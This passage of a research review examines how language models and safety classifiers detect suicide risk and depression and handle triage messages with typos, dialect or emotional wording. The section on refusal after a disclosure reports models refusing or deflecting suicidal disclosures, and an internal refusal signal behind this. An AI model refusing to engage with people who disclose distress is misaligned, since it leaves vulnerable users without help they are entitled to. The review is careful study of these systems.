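All the systems did poorly on the Ideation level, where the best F1 was 0.324. The category is small, and Krishnan and colleagues think that text alone often isn't enough to distinguish a passive wish to die from general distress. Systems may therefore misclassify messages like the late-night one.

One psychiatrist wrote the definitions and the prompt and assigned the reference labels to all 516 posts, so the prompt's advantage may partly reflect that it and the labels came from the same person. However, the psychiatrist wrote the definitions and the prompt before labeling the posts. Two other psychiatrists labeled 20 of the posts and never differed from the reference by more than one level, but 20 posts are too few to check the harder distinctions. Nobody knows what happened to the people who wrote the posts, so the labels record a clinician's judgment rather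 than the actual risk.

Every post also came from the same forum, so the study can't show how often OpenAI's tool would flag ordinary conversation, or how often it would miss a suicidal message among millions of others. Krishnan and colleagues left out posts shorter than about a sentence, which are probably the most fragmentary.

### Long posts and single sentences

Prompting Claude Haiku 4.5 to reason step by step before answering lowered its macro F1 on the forum posts from 0.562 to 0.435, although such reasoning often improves language models' answers. GPT-5.5, which reasons without being prompted to, scored only 0.505. Krishnan and colleagues suspect that on a long, messy story the reasoning drifts away from the definitions.

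They repeated the test on 405 single sentences written by a clinician, ranging from everyday remarks to statements of suicidal intent. GPT-5.5 did best of all the systems. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 72.1% to 76.5%, but its agreement with the clinician fell from 0.878 to 0.830 on a measure that penalizes large errors more than small ones. The sentences differ from the posts in author and length as well as tidiness, so the reversal doesn't prove that noise in the posts confused the models.

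OpenAI's tool did much worse on the clean sentences. In the simpler version, its F1 for high versus low severity fell from 0.850 to 0.430. Krishnan and colleagues attribute the drop to the tool overrating the milder statements, but that can't fully explain it, because labeling every sentence high-severity would score 0.50. Combined with the tool's accuracy of 50.6%, the F1 implies that it rated at least 60 of the 135 high-severity sentences (44%) too low. On the raw forum posts, the same version rated at most 26% too low.

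This tool missed a larger share of the danger in short, correct sentences than in long, unedited posts. Length may explain this, since a long post has more room for at least one explicit statement. If so, a short message to a chatbot may be more likely to be missed than a long, rambling one, regardless of spelling.

### Short messages and messages with errors

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests filters on short, untidy messages. The researchers used language models to write 1,800 messages with a median length of 12 words. Half were about a crisis, and about 56% of all the messages contained errors in spelling, grammar, punctuation or spacing. OpenAI's tool caught roughly two thirds of the suicide messages, while a filter from Verily, the health company that employs most of the researchers, caught more than nine in ten.

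Errors alone rarely set off OpenAI's tool. It flagged only one of the 900 ordinary messages, though errors were about as common in them as in the crisis messages. But the ordinary messages were about things like appointments and insurance, which are easy to tell from a crisis. Nelson and colleagues don't report whether the tool missed more of the crisis messages that contained errors, so it's unclear from this result whether misspelling hides risk.

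*Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* (Holley, Daly and colleagues, 2025) has a similar gap, because it reports no separate result for less readable text. For the study, a model wrote 125 journal entries that varied in readability, length and directness. A group of GPT models detected 94% of the entries that clinicians thought required intervention and correctly left 91% of the rest unflagged.

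Tests that add errors to existing text find some loss of performance, but none compared suicidal messages with corrected versions of the same messages. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) altered between 5% and 25% of the characters in posts about stress, mostly by imitating typing slips. Every model became less accurate as the errors increased. Even the 5% setting is harsh, because it gives a five-letter word about a 23% chance of containing at least one error. In *TrustMH-Bench*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered characters, words and sentences in mental-health text, and found that general-purpose models had trouble keeping the quality of their replies steady.

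A small loss of accuracy can matter more than it seems if a system acts by itself only when it is confident. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested general decision models, not suicide detectors. It set a confidence cutoff on clean text to meet a 95% guarantee. The guarantee held on other clean text but failed on text with errors, even though the errors lowered one system's accuracy by only about 1 to 2 points. A crisis service that tunes its cutoffs on edited examples could have the same problem.

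The best evidence on what people really type is in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026). Staff read 171,468 entries that 22 teenagers had typed on their phones and found 749 related to suicide. GPT-4o mini and a list of words and phrases that the researchers had adapted to teenagers' slang each detected 86% of these. Informal typing evidently didn't hide most of the suicide-related language, but the 86% figure excludes any entries too garbled or indirect for the staff to recognize. In the larger groups the researchers studied, suicide-related language was most frequent between midnight and 6 a.m.

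### People who do not name suicide

Many suicidal people never use the word "suicide." *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 78% of patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their last conversations. The late-night message doesn't use the word either, even with its spelling corrected.

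Song and colleagues compared detectors on Reddit posts, where most suicidal statements are explicit, and on 1,605 posts in which the suicidal thoughts are implicit. The table shows how many suicidal posts each system caught.

| System | Mostly explicit posts | Implicit posts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, balanced "expert" prompt | 84.8% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5, highly sensitive prompt | 99.98% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, balanced "expert" prompt | 90.5% | 94.0% |
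| BERT, a small classifier trained on the Reddit posts | 96.7% | 88.5% |

GPT-5 missed nearly half of the implicit posts with one prompt and almost none with another, more sensitive one. With the sensitive prompt, however, only about 55% of the Reddit posts it flagged were suicidal, judging by its scores. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, did slightly better on implicit posts than on explicit ones. Models can therefore detect suicidal posts that are worded indirectly, and the instructions can matter more than the age of the model.

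The implicit posts are a seriously flawed test because a language model wrote them and they include no non-suicidal posts. A program that flagged all 1,605 would get a perfect score. They come from *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025), which found that models often respond well to explicit statements but overlook subtle ones. In *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test for chatbots that support family caregivers, four models similarly detected an average of 37% of explicit crisis signals and 14% of masked ones. Those figures come from 17 scenarios and another model's provisional judgments.

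Evidence from actual conversations is more encouraging, although it comes from the company being evaluated. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot. A language model screened them for signs of suicide or self-harm. Clinicians then reviewed the conversations that the model had flagged but Ash's safety classifier had not, and confirmed that the classifier had missed 80 cases. In 77 of those, the chatbot had given crisis resources anyway. One user had explained a private code for suicidal thoughts, and the classifier didn't flag later messages that used only the code.

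Two separate systems can thus catch cases that the other misses. How often both miss a case is uncertain, because clinicians checked only 600 randomly chosen conversations independently of the language model's flags. They found six with suicide or self-harm content, and the chatbot had provided resources in all six. With so few cases, the true success rate could be as low as 54%.

Tests of chatbots rarely include conversations about suicidal thoughts. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that suicidal thoughts appeared in 73 queries, or 0.39% of the queries in a large set of health AI tests. Of these, 62 were forum narratives and only nine came from tests built around conversation.

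### Refusal after a disclosure

A chatbot can also recognize that a message is about suicide and then refuse to talk about it. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm from three collections. Without special instructions, Phi-4-mini responded to 21–28% of the posts, depending on the collection, with a refusal, a deflection or a generic non-answer. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 10–19% and GPT-4o mini for 3–7%. Most of the other models almost never did.

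Poor answers were much more common than refusals. A second model checked each reply against a list of 29 faults, such as ignoring what the person had disclosed or giving wrong information. On the Reddit posts, 18% to 64% of replies had at least one fault, depending on the model, and inattention was the main one.

Goel and colleagues then gave the models labels that identified the suicidal content. Llama's refusals of Reddit posts fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share of its replies with a fault rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Some models that engaged more also gave more bad information, including irrelevant support services. So a correct label from a safety classifier does not ensure a good reply.

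Instructions from clinicians worked far better. They covered how to acknowledge a disclosure, ask about immediate safety and point to human help, with different advice for three levels of concern. When the models received both these instructions and the labels, only 2–3% of their replies to the Reddit posts had a fault. The true rate may be higher, since the same research team developed the list of faults and the instructions, and a language model checked the replies. The team did not ask people in crisis whether the replies helped.

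Models may refuse disclosures because they misclassify them as dangerous requests. Goel and colleagues found an internal signal that accompanies refusals of harmful requests in general. They derived it without any text about suicide, but it also predicted which disclosures Phi-4-mini and Llama would refuse. Suppressing the signal almost eliminated Llama's refusals and greatly reduced Phi-4-mini's. In most of the comparisons, though, suppressing it also made faulty replies more common, and the models became less likely to acknowledge the risk of suicide.

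These refusals are a clear case of worse service for people who disclose distress. The subject of the message appears to cause them. Goel and colleagues didn't compare tidy and untidy versions of the messages, so it is unknown whether writing errors make a refusal more likely.

### What false alarms cost

If a detector misses an emergency, someone may die, because the time to intervene may be short. Krishnan and colleagues also list harms from overreaction: an unwarranted involuntary evaluation, a call to someone's emergency contact, or the loss of a place where the person felt safe to talk. Any of these can discourage people from seeking help again. Reviewers who see too many false alarms may also start to overlook real emergencies.

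As in screening for depression, most alarms can be false when real cases are rare. Nelson and colleagues also tested OpenAI's tool on 794 human-written messages from an existing safety data set. It caught 88% of the crises and wrongly flagged 10% of the other messages. At those rates, if 5,000 of every million messages came from people in crisis, the tool would correctly flag about 4,400 messages and wrongly flag about 100,000, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

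A correctly detected mention of suicide often isn't an emergency. Bloom and colleagues estimate that 14.5% of the suicide-related entries from one group of teenagers expressed the writer's own serious, current suicidal thoughts or behavior. Another 20.2% were jokes or exaggeration, and others concerned friends, celebrities or the past. GPT-4o mini found 65% of the serious, current, first-person entries, but about two thirds of the entries it flagged didn't fit that description.

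Bloom and colleagues add that teenagers often know when software is monitoring them and change their wording to avoid it. Some may stop disclosing suicidal thoughts or move to platforms with less monitoring, where neither a classifier nor a counselor would see what they write.

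## Depression models that worked for White but not Black Facebook users

A detector can also miss people who aren't trying to evade it. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) tested models that estimate depression from Facebook posts. The models worked moderately well for White Americans but hardly at all for Black Americans. The study used real posts and compared people by race, but it did not measure dialect, typing errors or grammar. Some of the Black participants may rarely write in African American English.

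### Participants, posts and markers

Rai and colleagues recruited 2,179 Black and White English speakers in the United States through the survey company Qualtrics. Participants shared their Facebook status updates and completed the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question questionnaire about depression symptoms. The average score was in the mild range, so the study mostly concerns everyday posts, not messages from people in crisis.

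The researchers dropped anyone who had written fewer than 300 words, which left 2,121 participants, only 438 of them Black. They then kept equal numbers of Black and White participants for each combination of gender and age, using five age bands. The final sample had 868 people, 434 from each group, and about three quarters were women. The median White participant had written about 14,300 words and the median Black participant about 12,600, so the models had similar amounts of text to learn from.

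Rai and colleagues matched people only on age and gender, so differences in income, education or how depressed people were could still help explain the racial differences. Their claim that this design rules out other explanations therefore goes too far.

They examined first-person pronouns, negative emotion words and "topics", which are groups of words that tend to occur together. Of 2,000 topics from earlier research on Facebook, 320 correlated with depression in this sample, and 23 of those expressed negative emotion. To see whether a marker worked differently by race, they fitted an equation of this form, with adjustments for age and gender:

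use of marker = a + b × depression + c × race + d × (depression × race)

Race is coded as 0 for White participants and 1 for Black participants, so the marker rises by b with each point of depression among White participants and by b + d among Black participants. It tracks depression equally well in both groups if d is zero, but only in White participants if d cancels out b.

The more depressed White participants were, the more "I" words they used, but this was not true of Black participants. Black participants used "I" more overall, and their rates varied about as much as those of White participants, so a lack of variation doesn't explain why their use of "I" didn't track depression. A detector that relied on "I" words could wrongly flag Black users who say "I" a lot and miss others who are depressed.

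Five of the 23 negative topics showed the same pattern: not belonging, self-criticism, worthlessness, anxiety about being an outsider, and despair. The other 18 showed no significant difference by race. A sample of this size could miss modest differences, but the result is a reason to doubt that depression leaves no trace in Black users' posts.

At least one of the topics may partly reflect dialect. The leading words in the self-criticism topic include "mess", "wreck" and "i'ma". In African American English, "I'ma" is an ordinary way to say "I'm going to", so Black participants may often have used it without criticizing themselves. Rai and colleagues did not test this.

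### The number that training data can't explain

The researchers next trained models to predict each person's PHQ-9 score. One set of models used single words and short phrases, LIWC categories and all 2,000 topics. The other used numerical representations of the posts from BERT, a 2018 language model. The regression method keeps the weight on each feature small, so that a model with thousands of features doesn't memorize the data from a few hundred people. The researchers trained and tested separate models for each group, and always tested a model on people who weren't in its training data. The table shows the correlation (r) between predicted and actual scores.

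| Features | Trained on posts by | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, LIWC and topics | White users | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Words, LIWC and topics | Black users | 0.204 | 0.126 |
| BERT | White users | 0.347 | 0.104 |
| BERT | Black users | 0.161 | 0.058 |

Even the best correlation, 0.392, is modest. If predictions and depression scores both follow bell curves, it means that the model ranks the more depressed of two random people higher about 63% of the time. A correlation of 0.132 means 54%, and guessing would get 50%. With 434 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the correlations less than once in 10,000 studies.

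The model trained on Black users' writing scored 0.126 when tested on other Black users, no better than the model trained on a similar amount of White users' writing. If the model trained on White users had failed on Black users only because it had never seen their writing, the model trained on Black users should have reached about 0.39. By contrast, the image filters described earlier lost almost all their dialect bias once 1% of their training prompts were in dialect.

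Missing data could still have contributed at an earlier stage. BERT learned from books and Wikipedia, and LIWC relies on a fixed dictionary, so both may represent Black users' language poorly. But the single words and short phrases came from the participants' own posts, so the model could have learned any expression that depressed Black users shared. A few hundred people may be too few for learning rare expressions, though a similar number of White users was enough to reach 0.392.

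### Is the questionnaire or the language different?

A questionnaire that measured depression badly in Black participants would make any model look bad. Random errors in a questionnaire reduce a correlation as follows:

observed r = true r × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If lower reliability alone explained the drop from 0.392 to 0.126, the PHQ-9 would have to be about a tenth as reliable for Black participants as for White ones, since (0.126/0.392)² is about 0.10. That is implausible, and Rai and colleagues cite two studies which found that the questionnaire works similarly across racial groups.

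A reliable depression questionnaire can still miss part of what people experience. For *Refining Black men's depression measurement using participatory approaches*, 36 Black men, Black women and primary care providers described how depression appears in Black men. They mentioned physical states and social pressures as well as emotions. According to the study, men may also see emotional vulnerability as weakness. A depressed person might therefore write about exhaustion or trouble at work without using many words for sadness.

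Rai and colleagues also suggest a cultural reason for the result on pronouns. They cite research in which European Americans tend to see themselves as independent, while Black Americans tend to see themselves as both independent and connected to others. Frequent use of "I" might therefore reflect unhealthy self-focus in European Americans but not in Black Americans. This is speculation, because the study did not measure how participants saw themselves.

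The models' failure is easier to explain if signs of depression among Black users vary from person to person, depend on context, or lie outside the words, such as in tone of voice. Different vocabulary alone can't easily explain it, because a model trained on Black users' words could have learned a consistent sign, such as writing about exhaustion.

Rai and colleagues also raise the possibility that depression "may not manifest in language for Black individuals", but their own table is evidence against this. Predictions from the model trained on Black users' words correlated 0.204 with White users' depression scores, which is very unlikely to be chance. The model must have learned something associated with depression from Black users' posts, unless it had only picked up a related characteristic such as age.

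### What people post in public

De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, argues that the results may reflect Facebook more than Black people's language. Posts are public, many people fear being judged for mental illness, and Black people may have more reason to be guarded because of racism. De Freitas expects more open expression in text messages, therapy or conversations with chatbots. Those settings also provide more context than the status updates in the Facebook study, which had a median length of only 10 or 11 words.

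Black participants posted nearly as many updates as White participants did, but people can post often without disclosing much. The results on worthlessness and not belonging fit this explanation, since both are painful to admit to friends and relatives. The pronoun result fits less well, because people can say "I" without disclosing much, as in a post about dinner, and Black participants used the word more than White participants did.

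De Freitas adds that a model's failure to find signs of depression doesn't prove they are absent. In an earlier study, De Freitas and colleagues found that many apps responded more appropriately to explicit statements, such as "I want to cut myself", than to vague ones, such as "I just want to suffer".

The researchers accept much of this and acknowledge in their paper that the findings might apply only to social media. In a Q&A from Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Rai suggests that depression may not appear in Black participants' "social media language", a narrower claim than the one De Freitas attacks. Guntuku, another of the researchers, says they don't know the reason and mentions differences in self-disclosure, online vocabulary and how people use social media. The two sides now disagree mostly about how much weight each explanation deserves,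 which can't be settled with these Facebook data.

### Were the models too weak?

Wang (2024) argues in *Large language models for depression prediction* that a model trained on Black users' posts should do better on other Black users than on White users, but the model did worse (0.126 for Black users and 0.204 for White users). In Wang's view, neither a lack of depression markers in Black users' posts nor the presence of different markers would explain this, and it casts doubt on the results because the original paper omits details such as the sizes of the training and test sets.

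The difference between 0.126 and 0.204 could easily be due to chance. With 434 people in each group, a gap at least that large would appear in about a quarter of studies even if the model worked equally well for both. If the gap is real, the model may have learned weak signs of depression from Black users' posts that are stronger in White users' posts. Wang's complaint about missing details is fair, but it isn't a reason to doubt the much larger gap between 0.392 and 0.132.

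Wang's second objection is that the researchers used BERT "frozen". They turned posts into numbers with BERT and trained only a regression on those numbers. Fine-tuning would also have adjusted BERT itself, which often helps. In *Depression subtype classification from social media posts*, a fine-tuned model sorted tweets by type of depression with a macro F1 of 0.957, compared with 0.765 for the best model given only instructions and a few examples. That comparison doesn't include frozen models, however, and the study leaves fairness to future work.

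Fine-tuning also doesn't guarantee better results. In *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2026) tested models on recordings of 1,108 primary care visits from 2002 to 2006. They measured how often each model scored a depressed patient higher than one who wasn't depressed. The rate was 66% for a fine-tuned model, 74% for a regression on LIWC word counts, and 77% for GPT-OSS, a newer language model not trained on the task.

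Newer models look better in the details than in these totals. When the models had only the patient's words, not the clinician's, the regression on word counts fell to 56%, while GPT-OSS still reached 74%. So what patients said privately contained signs of depression that word counts mostly missed. The models also worked from poor transcripts. The transcription software got 45% of the words wrong by one estimate, which Chen and colleagues consider too high. These errors evidently didn't erase the signs of depression, but they differ from the errors a distressed person makes. None of the study's four research questions concerned race.

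Weak methods alone don't explain the racial gap well, because the same methods worked better for White users. They could explain it only if they were especially weak at interpreting Black users' language. That is possible, but testing it requires results from newer models for each group.

### Interviews instead of Facebook posts

*Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) provides such results from transcripts of clinical interviews. It compares GPT-4o mini with Mental-RoBERTa, a smaller model already trained on mental-health text. The researchers fine-tuned Mental-RoBERTa on the interviews, as Wang recommends, and gave GPT-4o mini only a few labeled examples.

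| Group | Depressed people the fine-tuned model caught | Its balanced accuracy | GPT-4o mini's balanced accuracy (one example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 46% | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Hispanic | 0% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| White | 71% | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The fine-tuned model missed more than half of the depressed African American participants, so the gap in detection remained despite the private setting and fine-tuning. But GPT-4o mini was most accurate for African Americans with every prompt and number of examples that Junias and colleagues tried. This result is the best evidence that depression can be detected in Black people's language.

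This evidence is still thin. Only nine of the African American participants and three of the Hispanic ones were depressed, so each depressed African American participant changes that group's detection rate by 11 percentage points. The study also differs from the Facebook research in setting and model. GPT-4o mini may have done well because it interprets language better, or because an interviewer's questions prompt people to say things they wouldn't post. Running the same model on the original Facebook posts would help distinguish between these explanations.

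Junias and colleagues also told GPT-4o mini to look for "I" words, negative emotion words and repetition. If these markers mislead models about Black people, the instruction should have reduced accuracy for African Americans in particular. With one example, it made no difference for African Americans. With five examples, their balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.74, but White participants' also fell, from 0.67 to 0.62.

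The fine-tuned model wrongly labeled a Hispanic participant as depressed. Junias and colleagues suspect that informal wording such as "normal kid stuff" or vague wording such as "I don't even know" caused the error, but they did not test this by changing the words.

The models could fail for Black Facebook users without penalizing untidy writing. Correcting a Black user's spelling would leave the "I" words in place, and they would still be a poor indicator of whether that person was depressed. LIWC may have missed some emotion words because of unusual spellings, but spelling can't explain the pronoun result. An evaluator can therefore pass a matched-pair test and still miss the person's depression.

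### What it costs to catch more people

*Designing Digital Mental Health Tools to Support the Needs of Black Adults* reports that symptoms of depression and anxiety are about as common in Black adults as in White adults, but are more likely to be chronic and severe in Black adults. Public health officials have tested language models for detecting early signs that depression is rising in a population. Computer scientist Munmun De Choudhury warns in Science News' *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts* of "profound public health implications" if such programs miss a large group.

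Retraining a model can help it catch more depressed people in a group without making it much better at telling who is depressed. Junias and colleagues retrained Mental-RoBERTa to minimize its error on whichever group it did worst on. The share of depressed African Americans it caught rose from 46% to 74%, but its balanced accuracy for African Americans barely changed, from 0.71 to 0.72. Those figures imply that the share of African Americans without depression whom it wrongly flagged rose from about 4% to 29%. For White participants, balanced accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.65.

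A second method penalized the model for differences in error between groups. The model then caught 98% of depressed participants in both the African American and White groups, but only by also flagging about 85% of those who weren't depressed. It scored 0.996 out of 1 on the study's fairness measure, which compares only the share of depressed people caught in each group.

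## Medical triage when patients' messages contain typos or strong emotion

Triage means sorting patients by how soon they need care. Some hospitals use language models to help triage patients' messages, and many people ask a chatbot whether they should see a doctor. If a model underestimates the urgency because of how someone writes, that person may stay home with a serious condition. The best-known study of this risk found that emotional wording changed models' advice more than typing errors did. Later tests confirm that emotional wording affects some models, but they do not confirm that it reliably leads models to recommend less care. In nearly all these studies, the errors and the emotion are artificial.

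### Nine changes to the same messages

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) used two sets of medical cases. One had 61 summaries of cancer patients, written by GPT-4, each with a question from the patient. The other had 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors about their symptoms. The researchers left out conditions that depend on sex, such as ovarian cancer, and altered each remaining case in nine ways meant to preserve the medical facts.

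Two of the changes swapped or removed the patient's gender. Five were mechanical: typos, extra spaces, all lowercase, all capitals, and exclamation marks in place of periods. The typos affected 3% of characters and produced words such as "somekthing", which few people would type by accident. In the last two, a language model rewrote the message in "uncertain" or "colorful" language. One colorful version opens with "Oh god, I've developed a rash". The instructions for the colorful version suggested "good heavens" and "woah", so the result sounds more theatrical than desperate.

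GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered each message as a doctor would. Llama 3 8B then labeled whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, come in for a visit, or get a medical resource such as a test or referral.

### Changed advice and reduced care

Language models often answer the same question differently the second time. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore measured how often the advice changed when a model answered the original message again, and compared the altered messages with that baseline. They report three rates:

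- The shift rate is the share of cases in which the altered message led to different advice.
- The reduced-care rate counts only changes toward less care, such as from "come in" to "stay home".
- The rate of erroneous reductions counts only the reductions that went against a clinician's judgment that the patient needed more care.

Suppose that altering 100 messages changes the advice about staying home in 17 cases, 8 of them toward staying home, while resending the original messages changes it in 10 cases, 4 of them toward staying home. The shift rate is then 7 percentage points (17 minus 10), and the reduced-care rate is 4 points (8 minus 4). The table gives the results for the question about managing at home, averaged across the four models.

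| Change to the message | Advice changed (points) | Changed toward staying home | Wrongly changed toward staying home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful wording | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
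| All lowercase | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Colorful wording had the largest effect on all three rates. Typos changed the advice about as often as removing the patient's gender did, but rarely toward staying home. Writing in all lowercase moved the advice toward staying home much more often than typos did, even though it doesn't change the spelling and many people text that way.

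Advice can change toward more care as well as toward staying home, so these figures don't mean that 6.5% more patients were told to stay home after colorful wording. If both rates are shares of all cases, as the definitions imply, the other 6.4 points of the shift for colorful wording went toward more care. Colorful wording would then have made the advice much less consistent but barely changed how many people the models told to stay home. For typos, about 6 of the 7 points went toward more care, while for all lowercase, 5.2 of the 6.0 points went toward staying home. About two thirds of the shift also went toward staying home when the researchers swapped the gender or used all capitals. Extra spaces and exclamation marks moved the advice in both directions almost equally.

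The results for the visit question look more like a real shift toward less care. When messages were all lowercase, models withdrew a recommended visit about 4 points more often than when they simply answered again. Changes of any kind rose by only about 1 point, so changes toward a visit must have become rarer.

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports that advice to stay home rose 7 to 9 percent for all nine changes to the messages. That range matches the paper's shift rate, which counts changes in advice in both directions.

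Gourabathina and colleagues caution that their results reflect general brittleness, not a dependable effect of any particular change to a message. The models' overall accuracy did not change, so corrections elsewhere must have offset the extra errors toward less care. Those corrections don't help a patient who wrongly stays home, but they mean we can't use the study to predict whether a given distressed message will lead to more care or less.

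The effects of style are less certain in light of a further test, in which the researchers repeated the experiment with the usual randomness in the models' word choice turned off. The paper's text treats the shift rate for unaltered messages as zero, but its table lists 24%. Compared with that 24%, colorful wording added only 1.5 points on the question about staying home, typos 0.8 and all lowercase 0.4, while swapping the gender added 8.5. The effects of style nearly disappeared if the table is right, but if the text is right, even the mildest change altered about a quarter of the answers.

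### Larger errors for women

Most of the changes to the messages harmed female patients more. The models' advice about visits changed more often for women than for men, and the models more often wrongly stopped recommending visits for women. After the researchers added extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women. Advice about staying home changed more often for men, but the models more often wrongly told women to stay home.

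After the researchers removed the gender markers, the models guessed each patient's gender, and similar gaps appeared between the patients they guessed were male and those they guessed were female. No model guessed correctly more than 60% of the time, so the gaps may reflect what a model associates with women more than how women write.

The women and men in the data also had different complaints, which could explain part of the gap. In the paper's example of extra spaces, the patient is a woman, but the altered message contains the word "male" twice, once in the middle of "developed". This may be a printing error, but if the models received such text, the change with the 7% gap added a false clue about gender as well as spaces.

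### The same drop for every change

Gourabathina and colleagues also tested diagnosis in simulated conversations, using 1,333 cases, many from medical licensing exams. They left out the uncertain and colorful versions because clinicians, not patients, wrote the cases. Models had to name the disease from the written case, from one question and answer, from a longer conversation, or from a summary of that conversation.

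All seven remaining changes lowered accuracy in all four formats, by 5.2 to 9.1 points. Averaged over the formats, accuracy fell by 7.1 points with typos, 7.0 with all-lowercase text and 7.6 with the gender swapped. The paper concludes that conversation makes the models more sensitive to superficial changes.

The drop is suspiciously uniform across the changes, even though swapping the gender introduces no errors and the researchers had removed the cases where gender should matter. In the conversations, GPT-4 also played the patient and was told to answer in everyday language using the facts of the case. It probably corrected most typos when it answered, so the model acting as doctor would rarely have seen them. Yet the drop from typos was 6.5 points in the longer conversations, almost as large as the 7.0 in the written cases.

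A shared cause could explain this better than seven separate effects of style. For example, the researchers may have run or graded the altered cases slightly differently from the originals. The paper's significance tests can't rule this out, because they would detect a consistent difference in procedure as readily as an effect of typos. The researchers could check by running the original cases a second time alongside the altered ones, as they did for the patient messages. They seem not to have done so here, because they report 41,600 answers per model, which is exactly 1,300 cases in eight versions and four formats. Without that check, the conversational results are weak evidence that untidy writing harms diagnosis.

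### Medical students and practicing physicians

A doctor might respond to emotional wording, so a model that does the same isn't necessarily making a mistake. For *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave 800 original and altered cases to four models and to 36 medical students, whom the paper calls clinicians. Three students judged each case, and no student saw two versions of the same case. The alterations included gender changes and the uncertain and colorful rewriting, but no typos.

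The models recommended more care than the students did. They almost never advised patients to manage at home, and they nearly always recommended a test or other resource. This is compatible with the reductions in the earlier study, which compared each model with itself. A model can recommend too much care on average and still stop recommending a visit for a particular patient because the wording changed.

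The paper also reports that gender and style affected the models more than the students. It measures stability by mutual information, which indicates how well a rater's answer to the original case predicts the answer to the altered one:

mutual information = sum of P(a, b) × log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Here a is the answer to the original, b is the answer to the altered version, and the sum covers the four combinations of yes and no. A higher value is supposed to mean more stable advice.

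But mutual information is also low when a rater gives nearly everyone the same answer. A model that advises 1% of patients to stay home and never changes an answer when the style changes would have a mutual information of 0.06. A student who advises 40% of patients to stay home and changes a fifth of all answers would score 0.18, despite being far less consistent. The models' answers really were that lopsided, so the comparison doesn't establish that style affected the models more than the students.

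The students recommended managing at home over 30% more often after reading a model's summary of a simulated interview than after reading the original case. This result suggests that if a clinic had a model tidy up a distressed patient's message before a doctor read it, the message could seem less urgent, perhaps because the tidy version leaves something out.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a better comparison, with ten physicians averaging 12 years' experience. The correct answer for each case was the majority vote of three physicians on the original version. The table shows average accuracy on the three triage questions for the Reddit posts.

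| Rater | Original posts | Colorful wording | Uncertain wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1% | 83.1% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% | 79.8% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.1% | 80.8% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 85.8% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 73.2% | 61.2% | 61.4% |
| MedGemma 27B | 69.5% | 64.2% | 67.9% |

Colorful wording lowered GPT-4o's score by 10 points and the physicians' by 5. The physicians' drop is probably exaggerated, because their own votes had set the correct answers for the original posts, and different physicians could read the altered ones. So GPT-4o does seem more sensitive to tone than physicians. Llama's and MedGemma's scores dropped about as much as the physicians'.

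The rewriting was very mild. In the paper's example, GPT-4o only added the word "really" to a complaint about arms that hurt after a sneeze. It's worrying that such small changes can affect advice, but the test can't show how models respond to despair.

Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same, to check that the rewriting hadn't changed the medical facts. GPT-4o's accuracy on the visit question still fell by 8 to 9 points with the changes in tone, compared with about 3 points with the changes in gender, which suggests that tone has a real effect. DeepSeek's results are harder to believe. Its accuracy fell from about 83% to 61% with each of the four changes, whether in tone or only in gender, so the drop again seems to come from something the changes have in common.

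The models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and altering the messages often increased this tendency. In *The Medium is the Message*, by contrast, the more worrying changes were toward less care. That paper also found greater harm to women, which did not clearly recur here. Most gaps in accuracy between female and male patients were not significant, although MedGemma was consistently less accurate for women on the visit question.

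### Typing errors, missing words and rambling stories

Severe typing errors may have little effect on triage when a case contains plenty of detail. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that typos in 20% of characters changed at most 3% of a small model's triage decisions. The same level of errors lowered the model's accuracy by 12 and 16 points on two tests of logical inference. According to the paper, the triage decisions changed less because a medical case usually contains several clues to the same conclusion, and some remain readable. The late-night message about the sister has only 24 words, so one unreadable word could remove the only mention of sleep.

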